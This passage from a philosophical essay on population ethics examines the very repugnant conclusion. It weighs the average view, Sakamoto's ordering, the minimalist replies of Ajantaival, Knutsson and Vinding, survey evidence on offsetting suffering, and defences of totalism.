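Spears and Budolfson start from the premise that if implying a repugnant conclusion without a background disqualifies a theory, then so does implying an otherwise identical one with a background. Nearly every theory implies one with a background, and Spears and Budolfson do not believe that nearly every theory is unacceptable, so they infer that implying one without a background does not disqualify a theory either. Someone more pessimistic could accept the premise and conclude that no theory is acceptable, as Arrhenius's theorems might already suggest.

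The conditional claim is plausible because the people in the background, who might be far away or long dead, have the same lives under both options. It is hard to see why their existence would make it less repugnant to create people in torment when one could create people with wonderful lives.

However, under the principle of independence, unaffected people make no difference to which of two options is better. A theory that satisfies independence implies the unrestricted conclusion only if it also implies the original, so the background adds nothing. The theories that imply only the unrestricted conclusion, such as the average view, all violate independence. Their defenders already believe that unaffected people can change which option is better, so they can also say that unaffected people change whether a ranking is repugnant. Spears and Budolfson answer that one can find the rankings equally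 repugnant without accepting independence. This seems right for the ten people at −10, where the average view's ranking is no easier to accept than totalism's ranking in Parfit's case, and arguably harder.

A better defence of the average view is that the background has to be chosen after the excellent population. In the running example, the view ranks the terrible and barely positive lives above A only if adding A would leave the average below +1. If everyone in the background is at 0, there must be more than 99,000 of them. If A is instead a billion people at +100, there must be more than 99 billion. The unrestricted definition allows this because the background R can depend on A. But for any fixed background, however large, some excellent population is big enough that no number of barely positive lives makes the alternative better. Totalism implies the conclusion whatever the background,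 even if there is none.

The average view therefore still satisfies the avoidance condition in Arrhenius's second theorem. The unrestricted conclusion is a problem for the average view, but a different problem from totalism's.

### Past lives and the size of the real background

Spears and Budolfson reply that every choice has a background, because every policy leaves past people unaffected. A definition that excludes background populations therefore leaves out every decision anyone will make. The economist Partha Dasgupta calls choices with no background "Genesis problems" and dismisses them. Spears and Budolfson make the weaker claim that cases with a background matter at least as much.

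Past lives can change what the average view recommends. Budolfson and Spears point out that if future people will be better off than past people, adding more of them can raise the average across all of history even if it makes each of them slightly worse off. If 100 past people had welfare of 10 and 100 future people will have 50, the average is 30. With 200 future people at 48 instead, the average is about 35.3, so the average view favors this mild trade of quality for quantity.

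The actual past is only one possible background population, so whether it leads the average view to anything like the very repugnant conclusion depends on how large it is and how well those lives went. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) work out exactly how the size matters. If M people have an average welfare of c, adding one person at welfare w changes the average by (w − c)/(M + 1). When M is very large, the average view therefore ranks additions by the sum of w − c over the people added, as critical-level utilitarianism does with c as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable-value views.

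They also argue that the real background is enormous, because it can include animals, past life on Earth and possibly beings elsewhere. They estimate that it is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly larger than the whole future population that our choices could affect. If so, nobody could bring about an excellent population too big for the background.

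The ranking also depends on c, the background's average welfare. If the background averages 0, the average view ranks additions as totalism does, and just over 200,000 people at +1 are enough to produce the very repugnant conclusion in the running example. If it averages +2, each added person at +1 lowers the average, and the very repugnant conclusion does not follow in this case. If it averages −10, even adding people at −1 raises the average. With more than 275 people in such a background, the average view ranks adding 22 people at −1 above adding ten people at +9. Nobody knows the average welfare of every creature that has ever lived, so a defender of the average view cannot be confident of avoiding these rankings in practice.

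Large background populations are also awkward for rank-discounted views. In an example adapted from Tarsney and Thomas, each person again has 99% of the weight of the person before. Adding someone at 99.9 to 700 people at 100 then makes things worse. In some cases, no number of even better lives could compensate for adding one such person, which Tarsney and Thomas call the snobbish conclusion.

### An ordering designed to avoid both conclusions

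The economist Norihito Sakamoto offers a useful test of the argument. Sakamoto (2025), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, proves that a continuous ranking can avoid both Parfit's conclusion and the sadistic conclusion while favouring equality and counting any gain without a loss as an improvement. The value of a population is

f(g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ)) + (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n),

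where u₁ to uₙ are the people's welfare levels. The function g can give priority to the worse off, and f increases but has an upper limit. The second term is the geometric mean of welfare, which Sakamoto sets to zero if anyone's welfare is zero or negative.

For example, let g leave welfare unchanged and let f turn a positive sum S into 50 × S/(S + 50,000), which never reaches 50. A is then worth about 33 + 100, or 133. A population at +1, however large, is worth less than 51, so Parfit's conclusion does not follow. If the rival also contains people in torment, its second term is zero and its value stays below 50, so the very repugnant conclusion does not follow either.

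Adding one background person with a neutral life makes the second term zero for both options, so only the capped sum remains. Because f always increases, this sum ranks populations exactly as their totals do, and the terrible and barely positive lives are better than A once N exceeds 200,000. Under the average view, this result required a background of more than 99,000 neutral lives, and a larger one for a larger A. Under Sakamoto's ordering, one neutral life is enough, whatever A is. If anyone has ever had a life that was not worth living, the ordering coincides with totalism, or with total prioritarianism if g gives priority to the worse off.

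The same feature makes the ordering implausible for another reason, since adding one neutral life to A reduces its value from about 133 to 33. Sakamoto describes a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people that a single neutral life would ruin, and considers the ordering unacceptable. He also examines rankings that are continuous, count any gain without a loss as an improvement, do not disfavour equality and treat at least one possible addition to some population as neutral. He shows that any such ranking either violates independence, because adding the better of two groups to the same background sometimes gives the worse outcome, or implies that there is a fixed welfare level at which enough lives are better than any population of good lives. The second option is troubling if the level is low.

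Sakamoto nevertheless doubts that the unrestricted version of Parfit's conclusion is counterintuitive, and notes that Spears and Budolfson's theorem depends critically on the sign axioms. His doubt is reasonable where the added lives are all worth living, but it is harder to extend to Arrhenius's conclusion, where one option creates people in torment.

### The statement by 29 authors

Twenty-nine philosophers and economists, including Spears and Zuber, published the joint statement *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion* in *Utilitas* in 2021. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. The signatories include Tännsjö, who accepts the conclusion, and Ng, who devised a theory that avoids it, but not Arrhenius. Baker observes that, despite the statement, many people still believe a theory must avoid the conclusion.

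The statement quotes Parfit's original formulation, which involves no lives of suffering. A theory can imply Parfit's conclusion without implying Arrhenius's, so a signatory can consistently hold that implying the very repugnant conclusion does disqualify a theory. Spears and Budolfson reject that view as well in their article, but there they speak only for themselves.

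## Replies from suffering-focused ethics, and objections to them

Spears and Budolfson argue that repugnance should no longer count against a theory, because so many theories have repugnant conclusions. Writers in suffering-focused ethics, who give special priority to preventing suffering, instead blame the assumption, shared by most of these theories, that enough independent good can make up for bad, including suffering in other people's lives. Totalism is the simplest example of such an offsetting view. Suffering-focused writers object to offsetting because the people in torment gain nothing from the small goods that supposedly make up for their suffering.

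Christoph Fehige raised the problem in 1998, five years before Arrhenius named it. Teo Ajantaival, in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (2021), quotes Fehige's challenge to totalists, which asks how they can deny that enough lives just worth living compensate for many lives of torture if each such life has some positive value. Magnus Vinding, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, considers this a more relevant test than Parfit's conclusion, which involves no trade-off between happiness and suffering. He adds in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* (2022) that a very large future civilization would probably contain vast amounts of extreme suffering, so the trade-off matters for present priorities.

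### How minimalist views avoid the conclusion

On a minimalist view, one outcome can be better than another only by containing less of what is bad. In negative utilitarianism, the bad is suffering. In Fehige's antifrustrationism, it is frustrated preferences, so creating a preference and satisfying it is no better than never creating it. In tranquilism, which Lukas Gloor described in 2017, it is cravings. None of these views includes an independent good that could make up for a bad.

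If the 1,000 people in A never suffer, a negative utilitarian assigns A a value of zero. In the rival population, the 1,000 people at −100 contribute −100,000. The N people at +1 contribute zero if their lives are drab but painless, and a negative amount if they suffer too, so no value of N makes the rival better than A. One such A is enough for negative utilitarianism to avoid the very repugnant conclusion, even if other excellent lives contain some suffering.

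A minimalist rejects different conditions of Arrhenius's depending on what the barely positive lives contain. If those lives are painless, raising people from drab lives to excellent ones removes nothing bad, so it cannot make up for even a slight loss to someone in torment. The minimalist must then reject General Non-Extreme Priority, which requires that it can. If the lives contain frustrations, as Fehige assumed, raising them removes something bad, and a minimalist who simply adds up frustrations can accept that condition. But this minimalist must reject Dominance Addition, because adding enough people with frustrated preferences makes the population worse.

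Simon Knutsson (2024) rejects General Non-Extreme Priority and denies that positive welfare exists. He counts six impossibility theorems by Arrhenius, of which two compare different levels of positive welfare and four require that gains for people with positive welfare can counterbalance someone else's negative welfare. Arrhenius had warned in his thesis that General Non-Extreme Priority, together with transitivity, allows any number of very bad lives in exchange for enough very good ones. He expected this to bother "some theorists with a negativist inclination".

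Knutsson concludes that the supposed paradoxes rest on contestable judgments and that good answers have existed for decades. Besides Fehige, he cites Hermann Vetter, who wrote in 1971 that the existence of mankind is not a value in itself, and David Benatar, who argued in 1997 that coming into existence is a harm. His favourite answer is Clark Wolf's, which ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and lets other principles break ties.

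Knutsson is right that an impossibility theorem has no force against someone who rejects one of its conditions. But a totalist who accepts the very repugnant conclusion also rejects a condition, so the question is whose rejection is more plausible. Knutsson also suggests that people who find population ethics unsolved are more likely to publish on it. This might explain why the field neglects Wolf and Fehige, but it is not evidence that they were right.

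### Ajantaival's answer to Budolfson and Spears

Ajantaival (2022), in *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, finds three claims in Budolfson and Spears's 2018 paper:

- No leading theory avoids the very repugnant conclusion.
- No other theory in the literature avoids the extended version, in which the tiny benefits may go to people who exist anyway.
- The extended version is just as repugnant as the original.

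In response to the claim about leading theories, he points out that minimalist views avoid the conclusion and have defenders in the philosophical literature. If bads simply add up, these views still avoid it when a background population is added, because that population's suffering is the same on both sides of the comparison.

He largely concedes the claim about the extended version. Its original definition refers to tiny amounts of positive welfare, which minimalists do not recognize, so he restates it in terms of tiny improvements and concludes that minimalist views imply this version. On Archimedean minimalism, enough mild suffering is worse than any given amount of torment. Suppose 100,001 people exist anyway, each with 2 units of suffering. Halving their suffering while adding 1,000 people with 100 units each reduces total suffering from 200,002 to 200,001. Adding 1,000 people with perfect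 lives instead leaves the total at 200,002, so Archimedean minimalism ranks adding the people in torment as better.

Lexical minimalism gives unbearable suffering priority over any amount of bearable suffering, so it never accepts more torment in return for small reliefs. Its own extended conclusion is that adding any number of people whose suffering is barely bearable is an improvement if it spares one person from suffering that is barely unbearable. To avoid a sharp break between the two, Ajantaival describes a version with a range of intensities between wholly bearable and wholly unbearable suffering. The difficulty Baker and Thornley raised remains, because the range must still contain either a sharp break or two levels that the view cannot compare.

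Ajantaival rejects the claim of equal repugnance. He agrees that the extended version is as bad as the original for offsetting views, but says that only these views allow creating suffering for some people so that others may have goods that relieve nobody's burden. The trades that minimalist views allow, he says, at least reduce someone's suffering. He also argues that only offsetting views allow "rollercoaster lives", which contain unbearable suffering but have barely positive total welfare.

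Budolfson and Spears took the idea of rollercoaster lives from Douglas Portmore, who suggested it in 1999. In the running example, each life at +1 could contain 1,000 units of suffering and 1,001 units of happiness. The 200,001 people who supposedly compensate for the torment would then suffer about 200 million units in total, 2,000 times as much as the 1,000 people at −100. Under totalism, this population is exactly as good as one where the lives at +1 are drab and painless.

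A totalist might reply that people with rollercoaster lives at least receive the happiness that makes up for their own suffering. Many philosophers find compensation within a life easier to accept than compensation between lives, and this distinction fits Parfit's remark that other people's happiness does not reduce the badness of suffering in a wretched life. Rollercoaster lives are therefore a problem mainly for people who already doubt that bliss can make up for agony in a single life. They still show that "barely worth living" can describe something much worse than the drab lives Parfit had in mind.

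Ajantaival's comparison also depends on what he counts as repugnant. Choosing the terrible and barely positive lives means the 1,000 excellent lives never exist, and he does not count this as a loss. For a totalist, that loss is a large part of what is wrong with the very repugnant conclusion, and minimalists accept it in every case. He is more persuasive about lexical minimalism. Budolfson and Spears argued that lexical views remain open to repugnance because they must still aggregate across people, but their examples concern higher pleasures. If a view puts extreme suffering first, trivial benefits can never outweigh it.

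### The small hell and the near-perfect paradise

Archimedean minimalism has an implication that seems at least as hard to accept as the very repugnant conclusion. It ranks a small hell of 1,000 people at −100 each above a near-perfect paradise of 100,001 people whose lives are blissful except for one unit of suffering each, because the hell contains 100,000 units of suffering and the paradise 100,001. No increase in the bliss can change this ranking. This is an extreme form of Arrhenius's very sadistic conclusion. Adding up bads amounts to critical-level utilitarianism with the critical level set at a perfect life, so every imperfect life counts as a loss.

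In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* (2021), Vinding first asks critics to be clear about what the slight bad is. A pinprick in the middle of bliss may only reduce someone's pleasure from 100 to 90, which is not suffering. The objection requires a moment that is bad overall, such as a drop from +100 to −1, and anyone who has such a moment is in a sense a victim. This clarification makes the example less misleading, but the victims' complaints are still very small compared with those of people in hell.

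He next replies that offsetting views imply something worse, which he calls "creating hell to please the blissful". In this case, everyone in a vast utopia has 100 units of pleasure at all times, except for one moment when they have 99. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be good to add a small population of maximally hellish lives if this raised that moment to 100 for enough people, even though nobody in the utopia was suffering.

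Vinding has a point that this is more frivolous than replacing mild suffering with hell. But he himself calls the minimalist verdict on the small hell "unacceptably implausible", so the comparison shows at most that additive totalism is no better off. His main answer is to reject Archimedean minimalism for a view that gives extreme suffering lexical priority, on which the hell is far worse than any number of mild discomforts.

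A variant of the objection still applies to lexical minimalism. Suppose each blissful life contains one minute of unbearable suffering. A thousand people who suffer unbearably for 50 years endure about 26 billion such minutes. If minutes of equal intensity add up, lexical minimalism implies that this hell is better than a paradise of 27 billion blissful lives. This is less absurd than the original case, because a minute of unbearable suffering is a serious harm, but many people would surely accept that minute in exchange for a lifetime of bliss.

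### Flourishing lives that never exist

On any strictly minimalist view, an empty population is at least as good as any other. Creating the 1,000 people in A, or a trillion like them, does not make the world better unless they reduce suffering elsewhere. If even one of them has a mild headache, it would have been better to create nobody. Critics of antifrustrationism, including Arrhenius, add that it ranks a perfectly satisfied life of one year above a life of 100 years with one frustrated preference.

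Fehige accepted this. He compared a fully satisfied life to a barrel filled to the rim. Taking out one glass of water leaves the barrel slightly less full than it could be. Knutsson likewise considers an empty population the best possible one.

Ajantaival tries to make the implication easier to accept by distinguishing what a life contains from what it does for others. Real people care for friends, raise children and relieve suffering, so a minimalist can regard their lives as very valuable. To test whether happiness has value apart from these effects, he asks readers to imagine happy people who never affect anyone else and whom nobody will ever know about. He thinks failing to create them would not seem repugnant.

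This answers the charge that minimalists must regard ordinary lives as worthless, but it does not answer the objection about A. The very repugnant conclusion also compares populations with other things equal, so a minimalist who relies on the comparison to criticize totalism cannot dismiss it as unrealistic when the result is awkward for minimalism. And the isolated happy people may still seem worth creating.

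A thought experiment from the Center for Reducing Suffering compares Earth with Mars. Many people are horrified by the suffering on Earth, but few are horrified that Mars contains no happiness. This may show that a lack of happiness is less urgent than suffering. However, few people rejoice that Mars contains no suffering, so the lack of horror may show only that people seldom think about an empty planet.

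Wolf's ranking is milder because it can use happiness to break ties between outcomes with the same amount of misery, so it could rank a painless A above an empty world. In practice, adding people nearly always adds some misery, so the tie-breaker would rarely apply.

### Whether any good can offset extreme suffering

Even if the very repugnant conclusion is unacceptable, some goods might still offset suffering. The conclusion pairs torment with barely positive lives, and someone could hold that no number of such lives makes up for torment but that enough excellent lives do. Arrhenius's verdict on the two futures, one in which most people flourish and one in which every life is barely positive, supports this position.

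Ajantaival replies that views on which a higher good can outweigh extreme suffering have repugnant implications of their own. On these views, it may be an improvement to add any number of terrible lives so that each person in a large enough background population has one higher good, such as a few seconds of Mozart, instead of something that just falls short of it. This is a strong objection to views that let small doses of higher goods outweigh extreme suffering, but it does not affect a view on which only a whole excellent life can help to offset torment. Knutsson also considers that sort of view and still finds the exchange strongly objectionable, but here he relies on a direct judgment about offsetting, which the very repugnant conclusion no longer supports.

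Vinding tries to shift the burden of proof. In *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering*, he complains that classical utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have said little to justify the premise that enough pleasure can outweigh any suffering. The complaint is fair, but the claim that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering also needs an argument.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has offered an argument from general principles that no amount of welfare in other lives can counterbalance suffering beyond a certain depth. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he sees no way to give up transitivity or separability (another name for independence), but considers completeness open to debate. Without completeness, one could say that the mixture of terrible and barely positive lives is neither better nor worse than A, which would avoid the very repugnant conclusion without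 supporting the claim that suffering always comes first. According to the same summary, even if Mogensen's view is correct, it does not settle what to do about humanity's future, because the value of a population may not be all that matters.

### Survey evidence

Most people surveyed appear to accept that happiness can offset some suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. On average, participants thought that about 76% had to be happy for the world's existence to be better than its non-existence. Other participants considered happy and unhappy periods within each life and gave almost the same answer, 75%. This suggests that the public cares less than philosophers do about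 whether the happiness that compensates for suffering occurs in the same life or in someone else's.

In another experiment, the researchers showed participants a scale from −100 to +100, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. The right-hand column shows the percentage at which total welfare would be zero.

| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average required share of happy people | Totalist break-even share |
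|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 50% |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | about 99% |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | about 1% |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 50% |

The combination of +1 and −100 is closest to the very repugnant conclusion, and here the average answer was more permissive than totalism. With 820 people at +1 and 180 at −100, total welfare is −17,180. Participants probably did not treat the numbers as exact quantities, since it seems unlikely that they thought mild happiness could outweigh so much suffering. If so, their answers are a poor guide to how much good it takes to offset torment.

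When Caviola and colleagues told participants that mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense, the average requirement fell to about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes the overall pattern as a weak asymmetry. A weak asymmetry gives suffering a finite extra weight, and no finite weight avoids the very repugnant conclusion.

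Participants also disagreed with minimalists about creating happy people. They rated adding one extremely happy person to a world of a million neutral lives at 5.06 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no change in value. They rated adding an extremely unhappy person at 3.08, about as far below the midpoint.

Caviola and colleagues describe a much smaller pilot study that gave a very different result. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All refused, and all but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. But the question was about what they would do, and people may refuse to inflict pain even when they think the outcome would be better.

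A comment on the forum post *The psychology of population ethics* questions what philosophers should infer from such surveys when the answers look inconsistent. For example, participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. The surveys show that rejecting all offsetting is not simply common sense, but they cannot show that this position is wrong.

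### The case for accepting the conclusion

A totalist can accept the very repugnant conclusion and explain away the intuition against it. People respond poorly to large numbers. In one study that Caviola and colleagues cite, people would pay roughly the same to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. People may similarly fail to grasp how much good a vast number of barely positive lives contains.

This explanation is weaker for Arrhenius's conclusion than for Parfit's. Arrhenius's conclusion allows any number of terrible lives, and people who underestimate the total good in a huge population will also underestimate the total suffering. The example also doesn't need a huge population. Its 200,001 people at +1 would fit in a medium-sized city, and creating them along with 1,000 lives of torment still seems far worse than creating A. A totalist would do better to argue, as Arrhenius suspects, that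 people imagine barely positive lives as bad for those who live them, but correcting that mistake wouldn't make the torment less bad.

The better defence of totalism is that its rivals also have implications that are hard to accept. Budolfson and Spears write, in a passage that Ajantaival quotes, "If repugnance cannot be avoided, then it should not be." If they are right, totalism's most disturbing implication is no reason to prefer a rival, though they do not argue that totalism is true. The defence is strong against strict minimalism, which implies that a single headache makes a flourishing world worse than an empty one. That theory seems no easier to accept than totalism.

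A view that gives lexical priority only to extreme suffering can still count happiness as good, so the defence has to rely on the problem of small risks that Thornley raised for lexical views. Almost every action slightly changes the chance of unbearable suffering, so happiness would hardly ever affect which action is better. Ajantaival replies that a lexical view can still compare expected amounts of unbearable suffering on a continuous scale. That explains how to weigh one risk of such suffering against another, but happiness still makes no difference unless the risks are exactly equal.
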